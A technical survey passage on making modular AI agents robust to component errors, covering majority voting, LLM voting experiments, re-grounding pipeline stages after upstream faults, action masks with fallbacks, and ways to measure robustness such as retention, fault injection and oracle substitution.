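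Training a policy to tolerate one kind of error can increase the damage from another. Suppose training with independent noise teaches the delivery robot to average four readings of each gap. Averaging reduces the noise from 2 cm to 1 cm, so the robot can lower its threshold from 62.7 to 61.3 cm and use the corridor more often. If the detector then develops a constant bias of +2 cm, it measures a 59.5 cm gap as 61.5 cm on average. The robot that averages drives into this gap 56% of the time, compared with 28% for a robot that takes one reading and keeps the higher threshold. Training could also include biases of up to 2 cm, but the robot would then need a threshold of about 63.3 cm for every gap, including those that the detector measures correctly.

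## Redundancy, checking and recovery while the agent runs

Besides training an agent to tolerate errors, engineers can add parts that deal with errors as they occur, such as spare modules, checkers and fallback rules. The theory began when the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, how a machine can compute reliably if each of its parts sometimes fails. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts that he expected this to be possible because animal brains perform long chains of computation with noisy components.

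Von Neumann's construction replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit. Majority gates then restore agreement within the bundle. Each gate reads three wires and outputs the value that at least two of them carry. Suppose each wire is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, and the gate itself flips its result with probability ε. The gate's output is then wrong with probability

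q′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³)

If ε is 1% and a tenth of the wires start out wrong, successive rounds of voting lower the error rate to 3.7%, 1.4% and 1.1%, until it settles at 1.03%. Voting removes nearly all of the earlier random errors but can't push the rate below the gate's own 1%. Voting works only if ε is below 1/6. When the fraction of wrong wires, q, is close to one half, each round multiplies its distance from one half by 1.5(1 − 2ε). If ε is above 1/6, this factor is below 1, so the bundle drifts towards half right and half wrong and loses its bit.

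*Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) reports that, for a circuit of N gates, the construction needs only on the order of N log N gates, and the final result is wrong with probability on the order of ε. The proof assumes that the gates fail independently. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) credits Dobrushin and Ortyukov with the first rigorous proof of the logarithmic overhead.

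### Three modules and a vote

In triple-modular redundancy, three modules do the same job and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Lyons and Vanderkulk, in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, examined this design for computer circuits and also assessed what happens when the voting circuits are imperfect. If each module is right with probability p, independently of the others, the vote is right with probability

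p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three modules are right, and the second covers the three cases where exactly one is wrong. For p = 0.9 the sum is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Five modules would cut it to 0.9% and eleven to 0.03%. But if p is below one half, voting raises the error rate. Three modules that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

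Suppose the three modules are planners that all read the same detector, and the detector is wrong in 5% of cases. All three planners then reach the same wrong conclusion, and the vote is right in

0.95 × 0.972 = 0.923

of cases. More planners can raise this to at most 0.95. *Odds Law* (2026), which develops a general calculus for combining unreliable problem-solvers, likewise finds that correlation between voters caps the gain.

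The 0.923 figure assumes that the planners' own 10% error rate comes on top of the detector's errors. If each planner is wrong in 10% of cases in total, and half those errors come from the detector, the vote is right in 94.2% of cases.

The voter can also cancel the benefit. A voter that gives a wrong result 5% of the time lowers reliability from 0.972 to 0.923, as the detector did, and one that fails more than 7.4% of the time makes the system less reliable than a single module. In software, the voter may be a simple comparison that almost never fails. The risk is larger if the voter is a language model that has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

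Voting also requires comparable outputs. If one planner passes a trolley on the left and another passes it on the right, both routes may be correct, but their average leads into the trolley. For single numbers, the median is safer than the average. If three detectors measure a gap as 79, 80 and 500 cm, the median is 80 cm and the average is about 220 cm.

### A vote among three language models

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested triple redundancy in a pipeline that looks up a chemical's official hazard codes, such as H225 for a highly flammable liquid. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency website, a second turns the page into images, and a third, the safety agent, reads the codes from the images. They replaced the safety agent with three, based on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model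 that a firm could run on its own computers. The voter counts votes for each code separately, so if one model omits the first code and another omits the second, both codes still get two votes.

All three models received the same saved pages, so the experiment excluded mistakes by the first two agents. Each model read the pages of nine substances ten times. Three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons.

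To estimate the reliability of the whole, Tunctürk and colleagues first gave each model an interval for its failure rate. A Bayesian estimate combines test results with a prior, an assumption about the rate before testing, and the prior matters a good deal when there are few tests. In a simplified version with 20 runs and no failures, a prior worth one failure and one success gives an estimate of 1/22, or 4.5%, while a prior worth one failure and 19 successes gives 1/40, or 2.5%. The team tried many priors and reported the range of the resulting estimates. This range leaves out the uncertainty from testing only a sample, so it is not a confidence interval.

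They then fed the intervals into a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that here encodes which combinations of failures make the system fail. If Φ is the probability that at least two models fail and v the probability that the voter fails,

system failure rate = v + (1 − v)Φ

The network was evaluated once with the low end of every interval and once with the high end. The table gives the results for v = 0.1% and an assumed workload in which four in five substances have several codes.

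| System | Failures, substances with one code | Failures, substances with several codes | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, from its own results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

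Voting among the three models did better than either of the two weaker models alone, but not clearly better than the best one, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. On substances with several codes, Gemini failed 10% of the time and Qwen 43%. If their errors were independent, both would fail in about 4% of runs, and the vote would then be wrong even if the third model were perfect. Voting is more attractive when nobody knows which model is best, since a model picked at random from these three would have failed on 18% of such runs. However, the tests needed to justify voting also show which model is best.

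The calculation predicted about three runs in which Gemini and Qwen both failed, but there were none. This is weak evidence on whether their errors are independent, because the failures were concentrated in a few substances. Gemini failed on one of the seven substances and Qwen on three others, and the probability of no overlap by chance is 4/7. If Gemini's difficult substance had been one of Qwen's three, the vote would have failed in about 10% of runs, no better than Gemini alone.

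Tunctürk and colleagues also varied the proportion of errors with a common cause, and the upper estimate for the vote rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%. The increase is small largely because they define this proportion as a fraction of the best model's failure rate, which is tiny here, so the calculation leaves out errors that only the two weaker models share. Voter failures had a larger effect. With a voter that fails 5% of the time, the estimate for the whole system is 8.3–10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone.

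The repeated runs were not independent tests either. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the estimated range widened to 0.4–33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7% for the vote. Nine substances are too few to tell which of the two is better.

### A million steps without an error

Voting was much more effective in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of completing it.

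Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. In the worst case for a given p, all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, and the right answer wins with probability

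1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

We can see why by swapping right and wrong in any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and it is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original, because the original has k more right votes than wrong ones. This ratio is the same for every such sequence, so it also gives the odds of losing against winning.

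The chance of getting all the moves right is this probability raised to the power 1,048,575. The table shows how it depends on k.

| Lead required (k) | 10% of single answers wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 98.9% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 97.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1-mini, an inexpensive model, and a lead of k = 3. This took a little over three calls per move.

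Two properties of the puzzle made this possible. First, each step is small, and the model got the great majority of steps right. Voting on longer stretches would take far more samples, because complete correct answers would be rare. If the model is right 99% of the time on one move, it gets a run of 100 moves right only 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 almost never. Second, the prescribed strategy allows exactly one correct answer at each step, so a program can compare answers character by character.

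Third, the next move depends only on the position of the disks, the previous move and the strategy, so no call relies on a summary that might have left something out. But if a wrong position ever won a vote, all later calls would start from it, and no further voting could restore the true one. To prevent this, MAKER votes on both the position and the move before passing either on.

The fourth property is that errors seldom recurred on the same step. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. The full task still had some unusually difficult steps, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. Voting makes errors more likely on steps that the model usually gets wrong, and one such step among a million is enough to ruin the result. For example, if the model is right only 40% of the time on a step, the right answer wins with probability 23% for k = 3 and 1.7%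 for k = 10.

MAKER therefore discards answers that are too long or wrongly formatted and samples new ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, because they were rare. The main benefit was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps. An earlier version, which tried to repair badly formatted answers, had more of these double errors.

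Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle and that the prompt supplied the strategy. The experiment tests whether models can carry out a known plan, but it does not test whether they can find one or split an unfamiliar task into steps this small. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls MAKER's voting "stochastic redundancy" because it draws repeated samples from one model. That paper's mathematical model does not cover debates between agents, partly because the agents' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

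### When every later stage inherits the error

In the example of the three planners, the vote is right in 92.3% of cases, and most of the remaining errors come from the detector. Suppose a checker now reviews the result with access to the original camera image. If it corrects 80% of wrong results and spoils 2% of right ones, the system is right in

0.923 × 0.98 + 0.077 × 0.8 = 0.966

of cases. A checker that sees only the planners' output has no means of discovering that the detector was wrong. If it corrects nothing and also spoils 2% of right results, accuracy falls to 90.5%.

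*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* tests this difference directly. Re-derivability is the extent to which a stage can rebuild what it needs from the original problem. The experimenters split difficult arithmetic word problems into four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. Each stage after the first normally sees only the previous stage's message. The experimenters inserted a false intermediate step and a wrong answer at the first stage, then showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the second stage.

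Four open-weight models each worked through the same 120 problems in every condition. The table gives the share of right answers.

| Model | Fault, 0 later stages see the problem | Fault, 1 | Fault, 2 | Fault, 3 | No fault, 0 | No fault, 3 | One direct call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 69.2% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
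| Phi-4 | 19.2% | 53.3% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 25.8% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 20.0% | 38.3% | 51.7% |

Showing the problem to all three later stages raised accuracy under the fault by 0.392, 0.375, 0.392 and 0.233 on the four models. On every model, more than half of the gain came from the first stage that saw the problem again. For Qwen3-14B, showing it to that stage added about 60 tokens per problem to the original 918 or so.

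The longer prompt helped because of the information in the problem. To check this, the experimenters replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 19% with every word blanked, and it rose to 23%, 38%, 48% and 60% with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the words visible. The other models also improved as more words became visible. Prompt lengths stayed similar, and on Phi-4 the fully blanked prompt was slightly longer than the readable one but produced far fewer right answers.

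The study also added an inspector, an agent that reviews the pipeline's work. In the next table, the first two columns show accuracy under the fault, and the last shows how much a blind inspector changed the accuracy of a pipeline without a fault.

| Model | Blind inspector | Inspector that sees the problem | Blind inspector, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 81.7% | no change |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 77.5% | +2.5 points |
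| Phi-4 | 17.5% | 78.3% | −19.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | 41.7% | −13.3 points |

On the two Qwen models, the blind inspector did not change the outcome of any faulty run. On the other two, it did substantial harm when a run had no fault. Letting the inspector see the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points. On the first three models, the accuracy of this sighted inspector was close to that of one direct call, so it may have solved many problems afresh instead of finding the mistake.

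Giving each stage the outputs of all earlier stages did not make up for withholding the original problem. Retention was still only 0.21 to 0.28, because those outputs included the fault. When every later stage could see the problem, replacing the faulty message with meaningless text of the same length raised Phi-4's accuracy from 58% to 82.5% but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 60% to 41%.

Showing the problem again, which the paper calls re-grounding, also repaired damage unrelated to the fault. Qwen3-14B gained 30 points from it in a pipeline without a fault and 39 points in one with a fault. The gain was clearly larger with a fault on only two of the four models, but on all four in a second pipeline with three stages.

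No decomposition in the study reliably beat one direct call. Without a fault, the strict four-stage pipeline did worse than a direct call on three models, by 27, 12.5 and 32 points, and its 6-point lead on Phi-4 could be due to chance. The three-stage pipeline roughly matched a direct call. For problems that fit into one prompt, a single direct call may be the best protection against errors between stages. Teams may still need a pipeline when steps require different tools or permissions.

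The researchers list several limits. All tasks had checkable answers, the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and the study tested only one kind of fault at one place. The 120 problems were the first in the file, not a random sample. The researchers fixed their analysis plan only after seeing the main results, and they treat everything except the main comparison and the blanked-words control as exploratory. The fault did not detectably harm Llama, so the results for that model provide little evidence about recovery. They had also set a target of 0.9 for retention on most of the models that the fault clearly harmed, but the results were about 0.7. Widely used software for language-model agents usually gives later stages more than the preceding message.

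Letting later stages see the problem did not always help the agent recover from a fault. On a task about following moves across a grid, Phi-4 solved all the problems when there was no fault, 3% when there was one, and 6% when there was one but all later stages could see the problem. A stage may still rely on a wrong message even when it has the right information.

The same paper reports that extra copies of a stage brought no clear benefit, but this is a weak test of voting because on three of the four models a single copy already recovered fully from the fault used, leaving almost nothing to improve. Comparing the experiments gives stronger evidence about when repetition helps. MAKER's calls all started from a complete and correct position, so their errors were mostly random, and repetition removed them. In the faulty pipeline, a second copy of a later stage would have received the same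 wrong message. REPA's repairs, which restore a damaged agent's instructions, and re-grounding both supply information that repetition cannot.

### Overrides and their errors

Some agents have a rule that can overrule a module, such as the veto that Wolf and Musolesi give their rule module. This veto works as an action mask. The rule module marks each action as allowed (Λ = 1) or unsafe (Λ = 0), and the agent multiplies its action probabilities by these marks:

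new π(a|s) = Λ(s, a)π(a|s) / (sum of Λ(s, b)π(b|s) over all actions b)

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If the policy gives 0.5 to going forward, 0.3 to turning left and 0.2 to turning right, and the mask blocks going forward, the new probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the mask blocks all three, the formula divides by zero, so the designer needs a default action, such as stopping.

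A mask can fail by blocking a safe action or by permitting an unsafe one. The second failure is especially likely if the mask and the policy use the same detector. When the detector labels lava as floor, the policy may move onto it and the mask will not block the move. Such a mask can still stop a badly trained policy from entering lava that the detector has recognised.

Whether an override is worth having depends on what happens when it steps in by mistake. Suppose the delivery robot gets stuck in 5% of its trips through the short corridor, so its average return there is 7.2. A monitor recognises 80% of the bad cases in advance and sends the robot the long way round, which returns 6.56. It also raises false alarms in a share f of the good cases. The average return changes by

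0.05 × 0.8 × (6.56 + 9) − 0.95 × f × (8.1 − 6.56)

This is positive as long as f is below 43%, because a needless detour lowers the return only slightly. If the monitor instead makes the robot stop and abandon the delivery, for a return of 0, the false-alarm rate must stay below 4.7%. Whether the same monitor helps or harms can therefore depend on the fallback. MAKER can discard suspicious answers freely because a mistaken discard requires only one more call to the model. The blind inspector had no such harmless fallback, since its mistakes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

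A fallback also needs testing because it runs only when something else has failed. In the chemical-hazard experiment, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 errors by single models. The one failure came from the rule for missing answers. After a server error removed Gemini's answer, the rule required the two remaining models to agree, so the vote lost a hazard code when one of them omitted it. Tunctürk and colleagues had left this rule out of their Bayesian network. They suggest, but did not test, sending disagreements to a human reviewer, whose error rate would then become part of the calculation.

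Suppose each model omits a given code 10% of the time, independently. A majority vote among three models omits it 2.8% of the time, but requiring two models to agree omits it 19% of the time, almost twice as often as one model alone. A fallback that keeps every code reported by either model would omit it only 1% of the time. It would also pass on every false code that either model reports, which may be acceptable for hazard warnings but not for a robot deciding which parcels to pick up.

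## How robustness to module errors is measured

Experimenters measure robustness by disturbing an agent and comparing its performance with and without the disturbance. They have to decide how to summarise the returns, what to compare them with and which errors to introduce. Each decision can change which of two agents looks better.

### Measures that rank agents differently

Let J(x) be an agent's average return at noise level x, the share of its detector's labels that the experimenters replace with random ones. The table gives invented values for two agents.

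| Labels replaced | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The whole curve of return against noise carries the most information. A does better until about 27% of the labels are random, and B does better beyond that. A single number is easier to report, such as the area under the curve divided by its width:

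area = (1/0.4) × ∫ J(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = 0.4

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 6.1 for A and 5.6 for B. Retention at the highest noise level, J(x)/J(0), is 0.25 for A and 0.83 for B. The worst case, the smallest J(x), is 2.0 for A and 5.0 for B. A therefore scores higher on area, but B scores higher on retention and worst case.

Another measure averages only the worst episodes, for instance the worst fifth. Suppose that in ten episodes at 20% noise, A gets a return of 8.1 in eight and 3.0 and 0.2 in the other two, while B gets 5.8 in eight and 5.5 and 5.1 in the other two. A has the higher average over all ten episodes, 6.8 against 5.7, but its worst two average 1.6, while B's worst two average 5.3.

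The right measure depends on what the agent will meet in use. The area counts all noise levels equally. If the agents face either no noise or 40% noise, A earns more on average when fewer than 40% of episodes are noisy. The worst case suits dangers that are unacceptable even once, but it is measured only over the disturbances tested, so the true worst case may be lower.

Retention has two weaknesses of its own. At 20% noise it is 0.85 for A and 0.95 for B, although A still earns more. It also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If the designers added 10 to every return, A's retention at 40% noise would rise from 0.25 to 0.67 without any change in its behaviour. Subtracting the return of a randomly acting policy, J₀, from both numbers removes this effect:

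adjusted retention = (J(x) − J₀) / (J(0) − J₀)

### Choosing the baseline

A repaired system's retention is its score under a fault divided by a fault-free score, which can come from either the repaired system or the system as deployed. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* reports both fault-free scores for a Qwen3-14B pipeline, which was repaired by making the original problem visible to all later stages. The repaired pipeline was right on 60.0% of problems with the fault and 86.7% without it, which gives a retention of 0.69. The deployed pipeline scored 56.7% without the fault, and using that score instead gives a retention of 1.06.

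The second ratio can exceed 1 even if the fault does harm, because the repair also improved the fault-free pipeline and the ratio's denominator leaves that improvement out. The first ratio measures how much the fault still lowers performance after the repair. The second shows whether the repaired pipeline does better with the fault than the old one did without it. A team deciding whether to build a pipeline at all could instead divide by the 83.3% of a single direct call, which gives 0.72.

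Retention, the score with module errors divided by the score without them, can fall even when both scores rise. When a second later stage also had access to the problem, Qwen3-14B's accuracy under the fault rose from 53.3% to 60.0%, but its fault-free accuracy rose from 70.0% to 86.7%, so retention fell from 0.76 to 0.69. Retention can also mislead when the fault-free score is near zero. In Wolf and Musolesi's largest DoorKey task, the hard arbiter's reward fell from 0.04 to 0.02 with five random modules, which gives a retention of 0.5 for an agent that had never learned the task. Reports should therefore give both scores along with retention.

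### Injecting a fault

A careful fault-injection experiment has five steps:

1. Choose one interface and define the fault: what the wrong output looks like, how often it occurs and how long it lasts.
2. Run the intact agent from a fixed set of starting situations.
3. Run it again from the same situations, changing only the output at that interface.
4. Check in the logs that the next module received the wrong output.
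5. Compare the runs in pairs, then repeat the experiment with milder and more severe faults.

Pairing removes the effect of some situations being harder than others. Suppose that in 200 pairs, only the faulty run fails in 30 and only the intact run fails in 10. The faulty runs then have 20 fewer successes, a drop of 10 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only these 40 pairs. If the fault made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

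Injecting a fault into every run measures how much damage the fault does when it occurs. To get the expected loss, engineers must multiply this damage by how often the fault occurs in use. A fault that lowers the score by 40 points in one run in 1,000 reduces the average by 0.04 points, less than a fault that lowers the score by 1 point in one run in ten.

### Substituting a perfect module

Oracle substitution removes a module's errors instead of adding them, for instance by replacing a detector's output with the simulator's true state. It estimates how much the errors a module already makes harm the agent's performance, whereas fault injection estimates the effect of errors the module might make.

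*Beyond Tabula-Rasa* (Karkus, Mirza and colleagues, 2020) used substitution on an agent that solves Sokoban puzzles in a simulated 3D maze. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. A perception module turns first-person camera images into a flat map, a planner chooses the direction of the next move, and a controller drives the robot and pushes the boxes. The table gives success rates for mazes with one, three and four boxes.

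| Perception | Planner | Controller | Easy (1 box) | Medium (3 boxes) | Hard (4 boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed | Oracle | Learned | 100% | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| True map | Learned | Learned | 100% | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| Learned | Learned | Learned | 90.2% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

On hard mazes, a true map raises success by 3.1 points, and an oracle planner adds another 12.5. Karkus and colleagues conclude that the loss from perception is relatively small. This holds for hard mazes, but the loss is 9.8 points on easy mazes and 11.3 on medium ones. They trained all the modules only on hard mazes, so the perception module may have had trouble with the unfamiliar layouts of the easier ones. The 3.1-point gain is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 8 points if the two sets of 512 episodes are treated as independent.

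All three rows use a learned controller, so the table does not show how much a perfect controller would help the full agent. The agent still fails in 5.7% of hard mazes when given correct instructions, but a better controller might prevent more failures than that when the planner is also imperfect. The top row also replaces both the planner and the perception module, because an oracle planner needs no learned map. Nobody tested an oracle planner on the learned map, which may show an unsolvable puzzle.

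The planner was trained only on true maps, so its training did not include the kinds of errors found in learned maps. This mismatch may cause part of the loss in the bottom row, and training the planner on learned maps might recover that part without any improvement in perception.

Single substitutions also miss interactions between modules. Suppose that in 100 deliveries, a detector error alone spoils 10, a grasping error alone spoils 10, and both errors occur in another 10, where either would have been enough. The robot succeeds 70 times. A perfect detector raises this to 80, a perfect grasping skill also to 80, and both together to 100. The separate gains add up to 20, but the joint gain is 30. The difference is

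interaction = S(both) − S(first only) − S(second only) + S(neither)

where S is the number of successes with the named modules perfect. Here it is 100 − 80 − 80 + 70 = 10.

The interaction is negative when modules can make up for each other's errors. If 10 deliveries fail, each only because two redundant detectors are both wrong, then perfecting either detector prevents all 10 failures. The separate gains add up to 20, but perfecting both detectors still prevents only 10. Testing every combination of learned and perfect versions of three modules takes eight conditions, and the Sokoban table covers three of them. Replacing a module with a perfect one may even lower performance if the other modules have learned to compensate for the original's errors, as the planners did in the apple and puddle examples.

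### Why a module's own accuracy can mislead

Substitution requires running the whole agent, which is slow on real robots and risky in traffic, so engineers would like to judge a detector from recorded images alone. But the usual scores count how many objects the detector finds and how many it reports that aren't there, so a missed pedestrian in front of the car may count no more than a missed parked car behind it.

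Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to score a detector by its effect on a planner. Their planner gives a probability for each position x that the car may occupy at each future time t. They run it once with the true objects, which gives pₜ(x), and once with the detected objects, which gives qₜ(x). The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, added up over time:

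score = Σₜ Σₓ pₜ(x) ln(pₜ(x)/qₜ(x))

A detection error adds nothing to Philion and colleagues' planner-based score if it does not change the plan. Suppose that at one moment the planner assigns a 90% probability to braking and 10% to driving on when it has the true objects, and the reverse when the detector misses a pedestrian. That error adds 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76, to the score. When Philion and colleagues showed people scenes on which this score and standard ones disagreed, people agreed with the planner-based score 79% of the time.

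A score that measures how much a module's errors change the plan depends on which planner is used. A planner that ignores cyclists would make failures to detect them look harmless. The score also counts a switch between two equally safe routes as an error, because it doesn't measure how much worse the new plan is. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) instead weights each error by how strongly the planner's cost function responds to it.

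Both methods work on recordings, where the other road users do not react to the car. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a motion predictor's accuracy on fixed data was a poor guide to how well a car drove with it. In a live test, the predictor affects the car's behaviour, which affects what other drivers do. A slow predictor also leaves the planner less time. Engineers can use recorded data to choose which detectors to test, but they still need to run the whole agent.

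### Benchmarks that disturb the agent from outside

Benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning, like most other work in the field, usually treat the agent as one block. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than sixty tasks in robot control, safe reinforcement learning and multi-agent settings. It can disturb the agent's observations, rewards and actions, as well as the environment's dynamics. *An Empirical Investigation of the Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a smaller suite that is closer to module faults, since it includes delays, sensor dropouts and stuck sensors.

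Neither suite has a built-in way to corrupt the route that a planner sends to a controller. Experimenters can imitate a detector's errors by adding noise to the planner's observations, because the detector is effectively part of the planner's environment. For an interface deeper inside the agent, they must write their own code to intercept the signal. Pipelines of language models are easier to test this way because their modules exchange text, which a program can read and replace.

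*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) shows how much the type of disturbance matters, even for a simple agent balancing a pole on a moving cart. Glossop compared PPO and SAC with RARL and RAP, which train against adversaries. In most of her experiments, she applied the disturbances only after training.

With random noise that changed at every step, the four controllers differed little. RARL scored highest for noise on actions and PPO for noise on observations. A constant shift did much more damage, even at lower magnitudes, and PPO coped with it best overall. A shift of the observations that lasted only two steps had no effect on any controller, even when it was very large. Testing with only one of these disturbances would therefore be misleading about an agent's robustness. Training against an adversary brought no consistent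 advantage. Glossop started every test run from the same initial state, so the ranking might differ from other initial states.

Her score can also favor controllers that fail early, a flaw that can affect any average per step. It divides each run's total by the run's length, and a run ends early if the pole falls. SAC scored higher than other controllers under some large disturbances because it failed quickly. In an invented example, a controller that wobbles through all 250 steps with a penalty of 0.3 per step averages −0.3. One that drops the pole after ten steps with a penalty of 0.2 per step averages −0.2 and ranks first. Assigning the highest possible penalty to every missing step would correct this, and so would reporting failures separately.

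### Finding where a failure began

After a failure, engineers want to know which module to repair, but the module that produced the visible failure is often not the one that made the first mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined this in 95 failed runs of six systems of language-model agents. For each run, an annotator looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, then recorded every point where agents reused the wrong information. Agents reused it a median of five times between the first fault and the visible failure, with a range of two to eight.

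In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the error originated a median of 18% of the way through. Agents or tools detected some deviation in 31% of all 95 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the wrong information. A typical response changed the agent's next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

Labels that describe only the symptom are therefore little help in choosing a repair. The study classed 44 runs as cases of incorrect verification. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, 6 with a corrupted handover between agents, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective task description. Checking sources is the remedy for an invented fact, but it would not help if the task description was defective.

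Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and the paper reports no comparison with human annotators using the same protocol. The collection does include human labels for the decisive mistake. Claude's labels and the human labels were at most one step apart in 59% of the 88 runs, although they mark slightly different things, since the decisive mistake need not be the first. Claude also judged each origin only by reading the record. One could test an origin by correcting the suspected message, rerunning the agents from that point several times, and seeing how often they still fail.

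The study's firmest result came from a simple text search, which showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. A search for the faulty module therefore has to include the ordinary software that connects the modules.

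### Testing after one module changes

Engineers who replace a module need regression tests, which check that the update has not broken something that used to work. Tools for ordinary software choose which tests to run by looking at which files have changed. Qin and colleagues point out that this fails for retrained skills, because retraining leaves the training code the same but changes every file of network weights. Such a tool therefore selects no tests if it compares the code and all of them if it compares the weights.

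One set of peg-in-hole experiments used four versions of each of four skills. Each chain mixed skills from two versions and was run from the same 100 starting situations. Swapping a single version of the reaching skill for another changed the chain's success rate by anything from −59 to +55 points. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero, because the gains from putting in the one good version cancelled the losses from taking it out. Comparing the actions of the old and new versions did not identify the good version either, because its actions were only the third most unusual of the four.

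Their best procedure first tests each skill alone. If the old and new versions differ by at least 10 points, it uses that result. Otherwise, it runs the whole chain. It made the right decision on 39 of 48 updates, compared with 36 for either test on its own, and took half the testing effort of always running the chain. It also beat a procedure that ran the same number of chain tests on randomly chosen updates. Three extra correct decisions are too few to show that it is better than always running the chain.

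This comparison depended on how a right decision was defined. The reference verdict accepted an update only if the chain's measured success rose, while the full test allowed drops of up to 5 points. All 12 of the full test's mistakes came from this difference. An earlier evaluation used 30 episodes per test, so success rates could change only in steps of 3.3 points, and few results fell within the tolerance. In that evaluation, the full test agreed with the reference on 87.5% of updates and the single-skill test on 64.6%. With 100 episodes, the two tests did equally well.

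A module can also be changed deliberately, for example when a new robot body needs a new controller. Karkus and colleagues first used a rolling ball in their Sokoban mazes, then replaced it with a four-legged robot. They trained a new controller but kept the old planner. With true maps, the legged robot solved 73.7% of hard mazes, compared with 81.8% for the ball, although the legged robot had twice as much time and a larger maze.

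### Components that never ran

An experiment can report precise results for a feature that was never active. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, found several such cases when they compared their robot system's code with its documentation. They had configured the system to learn from demonstrations and rewrite its own skills, but no part of the program supplied the data needed to start either process. A setting meant to move objects by up to 5 cm had no effect because no code used it. The system also contained a learned planner that the tests never used.

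In a robustness test with that setting, the agent would have appeared to tolerate moved objects perfectly. Any injected fault that fails to reach the agent gives a retention of about 1, the same as for a fully robust agent. Besides checking the logs, experimenters can include one fault so severe that performance has to drop if the injection is working.

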